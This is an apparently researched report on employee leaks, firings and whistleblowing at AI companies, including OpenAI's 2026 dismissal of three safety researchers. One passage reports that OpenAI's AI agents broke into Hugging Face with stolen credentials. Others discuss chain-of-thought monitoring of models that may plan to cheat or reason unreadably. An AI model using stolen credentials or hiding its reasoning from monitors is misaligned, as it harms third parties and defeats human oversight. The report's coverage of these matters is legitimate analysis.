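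Meta confirmed the firings on 27 February. A spokesperson said that "roughly 20" people had been fired after an investigation and that the company expected more dismissals. Quartz notes that Meta did not disclose what the employees had leaked or to whom. *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information* (Roush, 2025) quotes The Verge's report, which links the investigation to recent stories about unannounced products and internal meetings. Those stories most likely came from the leaks, but no public evidence connects any of the 20 to a particular story.

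The twenty people dismissed were a tiny share of Meta's workforce of more than 70,000. Meta probably announced the number partly to frighten other employees out of leaking.

A rule that ignores intent is easy to apply because investigators don't have to work out why someone leaked, but no American company can lawfully apply it to every disclosure. Federal law protects employees who report possible securities violations to the SEC and lets most workers below management discuss their pay and working conditions with outsiders. Meta's statement to the press did not mention such exceptions, though its written policies may.

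The leaks also disadvantaged employees who kept the company's secrets. Zuckerberg said he wanted to talk openly but not to "destroy value by talking about stuff that inevitably leaks". If a chief executive says less at staff meetings, everyone in the company knows less about its plans, including people who might have spotted a problem with them.

### Benjamin De Kraker's ranking of Grok 3

Benjamin De Kraker worked at xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. In February 2025, shortly before xAI released Grok 3, he ranked the best AI models for writing code in a post on X, Musk's social network. He put three OpenAI models ahead of Grok 3, which he marked "(expected, tbd)", and labelled the list as his opinion. According to TechIssuesToday, he said xAI told him to delete the post or face being fired. He called the demand absurd and resigned.

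According to Windows Central, De Kraker said xAI had singled out the mention of "Grok 3 - TBD" as confidential. He answered that the company had discussed Grok 3 in an official blog post and that Musk had mentioned it publicly many times.

De Kraker was right that Grok 3's existence was no secret, but it is harder to judge whether its place in the ranking was confidential. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a later lawsuit quotes the confidentiality agreement that the company requires every employee to sign. The agreement covers trade secrets, ideas, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Readers could suspect that an employee's guess about Grok 3, unlike an outsider's, reflected internal test results. If De Kraker had seen such results, placing Grok 3 behind OpenAI's models could have revealed some of them.

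He said, however, that he did not know where the model would rank. If that is true, he had no secret to reveal, and xAI was really objecting to the impression his post created. A company can reasonably ask its staff not to rank its unreleased products in public, but that is a rule about publicity, and calling the post a breach of confidentiality makes it sound much more serious.

xAI did give De Kraker a chance to keep his job, by his own account, whereas Meta announced no such offer to its 20. The ultimatum also drew more attention to the ranking, because TechIssuesToday published a screenshot of the post when it reported the dispute.

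### Sulaiman Ghori's podcast interview

Sulaiman Ghori, an xAI engineer, described life inside the company on the podcast *Relentless* in January 2026. He had worked there for less than a year and left within days of the interview. IBTimes UK's headline, *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, attributes his departure to the interview. *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* describes the idea that xAI fired him as speculation. The timing makes a firing plausible, but he may have resigned or already been planning to leave.

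Ghori's most awkward remarks were about Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. He said the lease for the land was "technically temporary" and that this had been the fastest way to get permits and start building. The article suggests that xAI may have been skirting regulations, but a temporary lease can be legal, and Ghori did not say the company had broken the law.

Ghori's interview has a better claim to public interest than De Kraker's ranking, because people who live near a large data centre have an obvious reason to care how its owner got permission to build it. It is hard to call the interview whistleblowing, though, because he seems to have offered the lease as an example of how quickly xAI worked. Even if he had meant it as an accusation, California's main whistleblower statute would not have covered a podcast. The right-to-warn letter would not clearly have helped him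 either, since it is about risks from AI technology and does not mention building permits.

### Xuechen Li and xAI's source code

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers. He joined in February 2024, helped train Grok, and had access to components across all of the company's technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. That day he also received the last of roughly $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating he had returned all company documents.

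xAI discovered the transfer on 11 August. According to its complaint, Li met the company's lawyers twice that week with his own criminal defence lawyer beside him. He admitted taking the files and trying to hide it, and he wrote out a statement by hand. This is only xAI's account, but it would have been reckless to invent a written confession in a court filing, because the judge could simply ask to see it.

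xAI sued Li on 28 August, and Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order five days later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. Until then he could not even discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers or customers. He also had to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, though he could buy new ones.

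Lin left open whether Li could refuse parts of the order under the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The question mattered because Li also faced a criminal investigation, in which the authorities had seized some of his electronics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

OpenAI withdrew its job offer. In September xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of obtaining trade secrets by recruiting xAI's staff. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that eight engineers and executives had allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. xAI accused one of the others, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code too.

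Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. xAI had described what its employees did before they left but very little of what OpenAI did. It had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or made anyone's job depend on handing them over. Under California law, merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. The state's courts also refuse to assume that an engineer will inevitably use a former employer's secrets in a similar job, because that assumption would work much like a ban on joining competitors.

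The restraining order against Li also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Li never started work at OpenAI, so the court had no basis for inferring that the company had used anything he took.

xAI filed an amended complaint in March, and Lin dismissed that on 15 June. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal. She thought the company was presenting "routine" parts of hiring as sinister. Ruling for xAI, she wrote, could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Neither dismissal decided whether Li himself had stolen trade secrets, which is the subject of the separate suit against him.

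If the suit against OpenAI had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used its secrets. Sarah Tishler, who wrote the Beck Reed Riden analysis, thinks this might have been harder than proving the theft, because even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it works. She cites an earlier dispute over self-driving cars, in which a rival of WeRide demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after a WeRide executive left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast, and the court accepted this as evidence of misuse. The argument would be less persuasive against OpenAI, which frequently releases new abilities and already had some of the world's best models.

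### Barret Zoph's exit from Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is an AI startup led by Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI. On 14 January 2026 it parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Murati announced his departure on X, and about an hour later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the technology publication Core Memory that Murati told staff the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct".

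WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* gives a fuller account from a source with direct knowledge. The source said the lab's leaders believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct in 2025, which damaged his relationship with Murati. She then fired him over problems that followed, before she knew he was going to OpenAI. Around the time the lab learned where he was going, it raised concerns internally about whether he had shared confidential information with competitors.

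Gizmodo, also citing WIRED, presents this more firmly, reporting that sources close to the lab alleged Zoph had shared confidential information with rivals. Neither version identifies the information, and asking whether he leaked it is not evidence that he did.

Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment. In a memo to OpenAI staff that Bloomberg obtained, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo mentioned the reports of unethical conduct and wrote, "We do not share these concerns." Her timeline does not contradict the WIRED source's, because Zoph could have said he might leave without saying where he would go.

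OpenAI would know whether Zoph had given it confidential information but would have little reason to admit it. Simo's reply also addresses the general charge of unethical conduct rather than specifically denying that Zoph passed on Thinking Machines Lab's secrets.

If WIRED's source has the order of events right, the suspected leak was probably not the lab's main reason for firing Zoph. The lab had already fallen out with him and seems to have raised the concern at about the time it learned he was joining a rival. A company in that position has good reason to check what a departing executive has taken, but it is also likely to be too suspicious of ordinary conversations, since a senior engineer can hardly discuss a new job without talking about his work.

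### How companies trace a leak

Companies rarely describe their leak investigations in public. xAI's complaint against Li is unusually detailed because the company had to explain to a judge how it knew what he had done.

Security software can record which files an employee opens, copies or uploads. xAI says it caught Li during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent the removal of data. That was 17 days after the transfer and 10 days after he left. Li had deleted his browser history and system logs, and had renamed and compressed the files, but xAI evidently had other records that he could not erase.

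Logs are less conclusive when information reaches a reporter, because hundreds of people may have opened the same memo for legitimate reasons. Investigators then look for other evidence connecting one of them to the reporter. In a 2017 US government case, six people had printed a classified report that later reached a news site, according to an FBI affidavit. One of the six, the contractor Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the site from her work computer. If she had used her own phone instead, investigators could not have told from the log which of the six was responsible.

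A company can send each employee a slightly different copy of a document and compare a leaked copy with its records. Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker with emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap between sentences doubles the number of possible versions, so an email with 17 gaps can have more than 131,000, enough to give every Meta employee a different one. The method works only if the exact text leaks, so a reporter can defeat it by paraphrasing the document. Two employees who compare their copies may also notice the differences.

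Li first let xAI hold two personal laptops and his phone without looking inside them. He then signed an authorisation for an outside expert to copy his online accounts and make forensic images of the devices, which are complete copies of their storage that can include traces of deleted files. When xAI tried to use the authorisation, it found that Li had changed the password of the most important account on the day he received the company's demand letter, and that he had other accounts he had not listed. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the accounts.

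The authorisation let xAI look for its own files and for any communication about the company, its competitors, AI in general or Li's field of work. A search that broad on another employee's phone could uncover messages to a regulator, lawyer or reporter, even if the investigation began with something unrelated.

Li had left xAI and had lawyers to negotiate for him, but a current employee might agree to such a search just to keep her job. She may also have already consented to part of it, because xAI's standard agreement requires anyone who has stored its information on a personal system to allow reasonable access so that the company can check that the information is gone.

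**Interviews.** xAI sent Li a letter asking what he had taken and whether he had disclosed or used it, and its lawyers then questioned him in person. An employee can easily forget that a company's lawyers act for the company, which may use her answers against her. An interview can clear someone who is wrongly suspected because of the logs, for example by showing that a manager asked her to copy a file. The interviewer can also stray from the subject, as OpenAI's lawyer did when asking Leopold Aschenbrenner about his loyalty and his views on government involvement in AI.

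These methods work best on files and much less well on spoken remarks, such as one made at dinner, which leave no record unless someone present repeats them. xAI did not need these methods to identify De Kraker and Ghori, because both had spoken under their own names.

### Press, public and competitors

The five cases involve different recipients, and the companies did not respond to all of them in the same way.

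| Case | What the employee allegedly disclosed or took | Recipient | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 20 employees | Not disclosed | People outside Meta, apparently including the press | Meta fired them |
| De Kraker | An opinion about an unreleased model | The public | He resigned after xAI told him to delete the post |
| Ghori | How xAI leased land and obtained permits | The public | He left, for reasons that are unclear |
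| Li | Source code and other files | His own storage, although xAI feared they would reach OpenAI | xAI sued him, and he lost the OpenAI job |
| Zoph | Unspecified confidential information | Unnamed competitors | Thinking Machines Lab fired him, reportedly over other conduct |

Leaks to competitors and leaks to the press usually do different kinds of damage. A competitor can profit from technical details that would mean nothing to most newspaper readers, and it has good reason to keep quiet about them. The company that owned the information may never find out, or may find out too late to stop it. A news story about an unannounced product can spoil a launch or embarrass an executive, but it rarely helps anyone build the product. The company also knows at once that the information is out and can respond.

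xAI went to court over Li's files, whereas it only told De Kraker to remove a post. That difference makes sense, since source code could save a rival years of work and a speculative ranking could not. Meta's rule is blunter. The company says it will act whenever it identifies a leak, and its public statement draws no line between an employee who tells a reporter about a meeting and one who sends designs to another company. It may still punish them differently in practice.

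Some disclosures are of little use to competitors, so a company's fear of competitors is a poor reason to punish them. Ghori's remarks about a lease might interest local officials, but they were unlikely to help OpenAI train a better model. If xAI did fire him for the interview, its motive was more likely embarrassment or legal risk than the loss of a technical advantage.

### Do companies punish favourable leaks?

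Leaking good news about an unreleased model breaks the same rule as leaking bad news. If companies punished only leaks of bad news, their confidentiality rules would partly serve to control criticism. The evidence that companies punish leaks this selectively is suggestive at best.

De Kraker thought xAI was probably angry because he had not predicted a higher rank for Grok 3. The best test would be how xAI treated another employee who had publicly ranked the model first. If the company had not objected to that post, its complaint about confidentiality would look like an excuse, because both posts would have revealed the same kind of information. No such case is public. Musk's comments about Grok 3 are not comparable, because the head of a company can decide what it discloses.

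Ghori's interview is more ambiguous. He appears to have admired xAI's speed, but his example of it made the company look evasive. If he was dismissed, that would suggest that good intentions do not protect an employee whose remarks cause trouble. This is consistent with Meta's rule about intent, but it does not show what happens when an employee's unauthorised remarks make the company look good.

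Both sides of the Zoph dispute benefited from information that reached reporters without an official announcement. The anonymous account in WIRED supported Thinking Machines Lab's decision to fire him, and Simo's internal memo defended OpenAI's decision to hire him. Executives may have approved both disclosures, in which case neither was a leak. Favourable leaks are also hard to count because a company can decide afterwards not to treat a helpful disclosure as a leak.

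News coverage also overrepresents people fired for criticising their company, because journalists want those stories and people fired for revealing a new feature may prefer to find another job quietly. Some of the 20 employees Meta fired may have leaked flattering product news, and the public would not know.

A pending lawsuit may produce better evidence about how xAI treats critics. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued the company in California. He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was not giving safety enough priority as it developed Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present to its leaders on the subject. If his claim is true, xAI punished him for criticism he had kept inside the company, not for a leak. His lawyers can ask the court to order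 xAI to hand over records of why it dismissed him and how it treated colleagues who raised no such complaints.

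## OpenAI's 2026 firing of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni and said they had mishandled sensitive information. They replied that they had been doing their jobs, which for Korbak and Balesni meant talking to outside safety organisations. OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over a document he sent to outside researchers, but by 2026 the company was itself inviting outsiders to investigate a serious incident.

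### The Hugging Face incident

In the incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. In August, 28 members of Congress demanded more information, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). In their letter, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

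OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report on 26 August. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had six days of access. Rep. Greg Casar objected that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. He also pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

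Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a later House letter that cites The New York Times. The account is second-hand, but OpenAI's slowness to notice the break-in makes it easier to believe. Constantin does not name the two employees or connect them to the three researchers whom OpenAI later fired.

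OpenAI has provided some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On 29 October it said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. A replay is an easier test than the original, because the people who build the monitors know what went wrong. Even so, 30 hours is long enough that a much weaker monitor might still have given staff a chance to intervene.

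### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni both studied how to supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model plans to cheat on a test, the plan may appear in that text, where a person or another program can catch it. The method fails if the model reasons in a form that people cannot read. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper, which they wrote with people from across the industry. Its title called this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity".

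Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work at OpenAI in a letter published on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had helped find out why the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in OpenAI's Astra-class models, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led the company's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

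Korbak and Balesni needed outside contacts for this work, and they also had to handle some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets. A researcher who warns that a new model's reasoning has become harder to read may have to reveal how the model works to explain why, since the danger may come from the company's research methods. A competitor could use the same explanation to copy the model.

### The phone inspections

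On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

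That month OpenAI's security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It found conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, in which someone had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a fixed time. OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs.

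Accounts differ on who had been writing to Greenblatt. Constantin's summary of the House letter says all three had, whereas the Free Press Journal says "some of them" had. The difference matters most for Wang, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with outsiders.

A deletion timer is poor evidence of what anyone wrote. Signal lets people turn it on for every new chat, and many security-conscious users do so to limit what a thief could find on a stolen phone. But it also prevents an employer from checking what an employee told an outsider, so a company could reasonably forbid it for conversations about work. If OpenAI had such a rule, using the timer may have been a violation in itself; otherwise, it should have counted for little without other evidence.

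Greenblatt knows what he received, but even if he denied receiving confidential information, that would not fully settle the matter, because he and OpenAI might disagree about which details were confidential. His employer, Redwood, also had approved access during the summer, so some of its conversations with OpenAI were legitimate. Permission to discuss one incident, however, would not normally cover the design of OpenAI's models.

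California employers normally may not ask workers to show them private accounts or messages. Section 980 of the state's Labor Code makes an exception for material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, as long as it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The exception probably covers a leak inquiry. An employee can still refuse, but one the company already suspects may feel she has little choice.

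### The date of the firings

OpenAI fired the three researchers in the week beginning Monday 28 September 2026. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. Other reports could suggest 9 October, because OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals and named the researchers that Friday. But OpenAI wrote in its post that day that it had parted ways with them "last week", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and the researchers had used the same words a day earlier.

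The dismissals also took place before the first Wall Street Journal report, which appeared on Thursday 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried OpenAI's confirmation by 2:04 p.m. Eastern time that day, just after 11 a.m. in San Francisco. OpenAI more likely fired the three between 28 and 30 September than early that morning, which would have left the Journal only a few hours to learn of it, seek comment and publish. The Free Press Journal may have confused the day of the dismissals with the day the public heard about them.

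The Journal's first version did not name the researchers. It later identified all three with help from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they did not tell the press. If so, someone else disclosed a confidential personnel matter very soon after OpenAI fired them for mishandling information.

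### The claims on each side

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
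|---|---|---|
| Company rules | All three broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, in a pattern of misconduct | They followed the norms of the time, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation |
| Sharing with outsiders | They mishandled information "outside established company procedures" | They shared nothing confidential outside the company |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It has not linked the firings to METR | OpenAI told him that the way he communicated with METR was the reason, although talking to METR was his job |
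| Balesni's work with other companies | It has given no specific public reason for dismissing him | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and checked with his managers |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | It has given no specific public reason for dismissing her | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |
| Motive | The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |

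OpenAI may have good reasons for giving so little detail. Describing what someone leaked spreads it further, and a former employee can sue over a false accusation. But because the company spoke of three people and a "pattern", outsiders cannot tell who did what. In one statement to the Journal, it mentioned policies on "accessing and handling" information. "Accessing" could refer to Wang's email access and "handling" to the other two researchers, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

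Korbak's account and OpenAI's can both be true. OpenAI says it did not punish anyone for speaking out, while Korbak says it objected to how he spoke to METR. Perhaps OpenAI wanted METR to investigate only through supervised meetings, and he answered questions informally. OpenAI would see that as a breach of procedure, though Korbak might see it as the only way to help METR properly understand the incident in the few days it had.

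The researchers' point about unfinished policies only partly helps Korbak, because an employee cannot easily break an unwritten rule but cannot treat its absence as permission either. OpenAI presumably had a general confidentiality policy throughout, which may be what it means by "clear policies". METR could disclose what Korbak told it, but it probably owes OpenAI confidentiality and needs the company's cooperation.

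The three researchers say they shared nothing confidential, by which they most likely mean nothing they were not authorised to share. Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with Korbak's role as METR's technical contact, which must have involved discussing things the public did not know. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write more carefully that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs".

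Balesni says he discussed his cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported it. This gives him a better defence than Aschenbrenner, who did not claim that anyone had approved his document. But Balesni may have misunderstood, and an executive could support an industry agreement without approving every document sent to promote it. Like Aschenbrenner, he seems to have decided for himself which details were too sensitive to send. Comparing his originals with the edited versions would show how well he judged this, and his messages to managers would show what they knew.

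Wang's account is the easiest to check. She says the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox and weren't marked as someone else's. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she says, she told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to remove her access. OpenAI should have records of both requests, and its mail system may have logged which messages she opened. If the records support her, dismissal looks extremely harsh, but if they show that she opened many such messages over several weeks, her explanation covers only a small part of what happened.

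All three deny being the source of The Information's article and say it harmed their efforts to get companies to limit unreadable designs. They do not explain how, though companies may be less willing to give up a technique after learning that a rival already uses it. An investigator could find a motive to leak just as plausible, because people who worry about unreadable models might want the public to know about one. That worry is a reason to question someone, but it is very weak evidence of guilt. In its public statements in the first days of October, OpenAI accused nobody of being the article's source.

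It is also unclear what the inquiry was about. The Free Press Journal refers to model designs, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean its computing systems. The researchers also mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they say is based on a mistake and which OpenAI never raised with them. The company may have investigated leaks, informal contacts and misdirected emails at the same time, although these are different problems.

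Casar quickly suggested on X that OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. That word does not appear in the researchers' letter, and it does not fit well with their defence that talking to outsiders was normal, authorised work. A whistleblower usually expects the employer to object. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, reserved judgement on the dismissals but doubted that any law protected this kind of contact.

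### OpenAI's security case

OpenAI has good reason to worry about its own employees. On 30 September, security staff sweeping a conference room found a recording device plugged into the back of a television and hidden with toilet paper. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), another Associated Press report, confirms that authorities arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan and charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

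Executives often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments in that room, according to the FBI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the device had advanced encryption and a way of sending data meant to escape detection. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan wanted with the recordings. By mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak, and OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

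The Free Press Journal writes that the dismissals came after this arrest. The order was the reverse:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information publishes its article on Astra |
| September | OpenAI's security team asks to inspect the three researchers' phones |
| 24 September | Alfozan allegedly begins asking a chatbot how to build and install recording devices |
| Between 28 September and 1 October | OpenAI fires the three researchers |
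| 30 September | OpenAI finds the device and contacts the FBI |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the three dismissals |
| 5 October | Alfozan allegedly goes back to the room and looks behind the television |
| 8 October | The three publish their letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the three dismissals. It also fires Alfozan, and the FBI arrests him |
| By 23 October | The Journal publishes its fuller report on the phones and Signal chats |

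OpenAI found the device on the last day of September, so the discovery is very unlikely to have prompted the phone inspections. It might have made executives less forgiving if they decided on the firings that day or the next, but nothing public suggests this. The sweep also did not require access to anyone's private messages. The case is good evidence that OpenAI faces threats from inside, but it provides no evidence about Korbak, Wang or Balesni.

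OpenAI fired Alfozan nine days after it found the device, a delay that looks lenient compared with the researchers' abrupt removal. The company says it coordinated the timing with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. In the meantime, it restricted his access and put him on leave. Forlini considers his return to the room another security failure. It may be one, but the Associated Press reports that OpenAI had by then installed a camera there, which recorded him and gave the FBI useful evidence.

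OpenAI can make a better case by arguing more narrowly that a company could reasonably insist that staff use approved channels, and could discipline people who repeatedly refused. Korbak and Balesni knew about designs that competitors would badly want. OpenAI cannot secure an outside researcher's phone, and once messages delete themselves it cannot find out what information it has lost. Even if Greenblatt was completely trustworthy, someone could have hacked him.

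This argument supports a rule about channels much more clearly than dismissing three people without warning. The researchers say that conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next. If they are right, OpenAI could have got most of the benefit by announcing the rule and enforcing it from then on. If they had already ignored such a rule several times, as "pattern of misconduct" might imply, immediate dismissal is easier to justify. Past warnings would help show which account is correct, but neither side has mentioned any.

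### The claim of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues claim that OpenAI's handling of the firings has made their former coworkers "afraid to speak". They sent their letter to three of the company's oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, and asked for it to be shared widely inside OpenAI. In a separate post, Wang warned employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next, "without being told why".

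There is little direct evidence. The three presumably heard from former colleagues, but they quote none of them, and they are not neutral, having just lost their jobs. Forlini reports a debate inside OpenAI about the firings, so at least some employees were still willing to argue about them. That is little evidence that they would still call METR, and a reporter would find no trace of an employee who had quietly stopped talking to outsiders.

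The reasons to expect such an effect are stronger than the evidence for it. If staff don't know exactly which rule a colleague broke, cautious ones will avoid even conversations that the company would have allowed. But OpenAI answered the researchers' letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement, so employees may know more than outsiders do. If the memo described the violations clearly, it may have reassured employees whose own contacts were plainly different.

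Wang's dismissal could be especially damaging. Security teams want employees to admit mistakes quickly, because a breach reported within minutes is usually easier to contain. If her account is accurate and colleagues believe it, the next person who opens the wrong email has a strong reason to say nothing. That would make OpenAI less secure, whatever one thinks about contacts with outside researchers.

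The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or severely restrict its work with METR. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of its embedded assessors in November under terms described in the next section. But formal access cannot completely replace informal contact. Evaluators often learn what to ask for from employees who know where the problems are, and frightened employees would drop those conversations first.

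OpenAI could measure some of this, since it knows how many reports reach its hotline and could ask an outside body to survey safety staff anonymously. The researchers asked for a clear account of how employees may work with external safety organisations. Such rules would also protect the company's secrets, because people are more likely to respect limits they understand.

### The House letter and other inquiries

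Even before the dismissals, Rep. Greg Casar had called OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face incident inadequate in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again. They expressed concern that Altman had fired "apparent whistleblowers" while the company was still having security incidents. They asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

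The members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full answer could show how the company had treated similar conduct before, and would be more useful if it also covered employees who had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs.

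The members also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had replied to Casar's earlier questions on 31 August without mentioning the two employees who had warned about poor monitoring. Their warnings bear directly on whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, and a company that wanted to give Congress a full account would have included them. But the omission does not prove that OpenAI hid anything, since Constantin does not report whether the earlier questions covered internal warnings.

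The Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. That promise would not have resolved this dispute, because OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in it. To make a difference, it would have to specify which outsiders employees may talk to and what they may tell them.

The members asked OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, but the pause had apparently ended four weeks before they wrote. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates a pause in training and evaluating those models from 20 September to 1 October.

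Companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress, but regulators can often compel them to produce records. In the week of the firings, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models. The Federal Trade Commission had also begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan does not report that either inquiry concerns the dismissals, but both could easily extend to how executives handled the earlier warnings about monitoring.

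## How company policies and laws now answer the letter's four demands

No major AI company has publicly accepted all four principles of the right-to-warn letter. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly given up contracts that forbid criticism, and California now requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. But an employee in the United States who publicly discloses confidential information about a danger has little more protection than she had in June 2024.

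### Which companies have published a policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version is the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and at least partly follows eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it may have planned some of the changes anyway.

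Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). By late January 2026, the company had released one covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Around that time, AIWI judged that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no policy or only fragments of one. AIWI rates only how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, so these three could still have good internal systems.

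The table gives the position in December 2026, as far as public evidence shows.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Mostly met. It dropped its non-disparagement clauses, except mutual ones | Mostly met. It promised not to enforce them against people who raise safety concerns | No known commitment |
| 2. Anonymous process | Partly met. Its compliance team runs a hotline | Partly met. It has internal channels | Probably partly met, because California law requires a channel |
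| 3. Open criticism | Not met for confidential information | Some staff warn about AI in public, but have no known right to reveal confidential information | No known commitment |
| 4. Last-resort disclosure | Not met, except where EU law requires it | No known commitment | No known commitment |

### Criticism and equity

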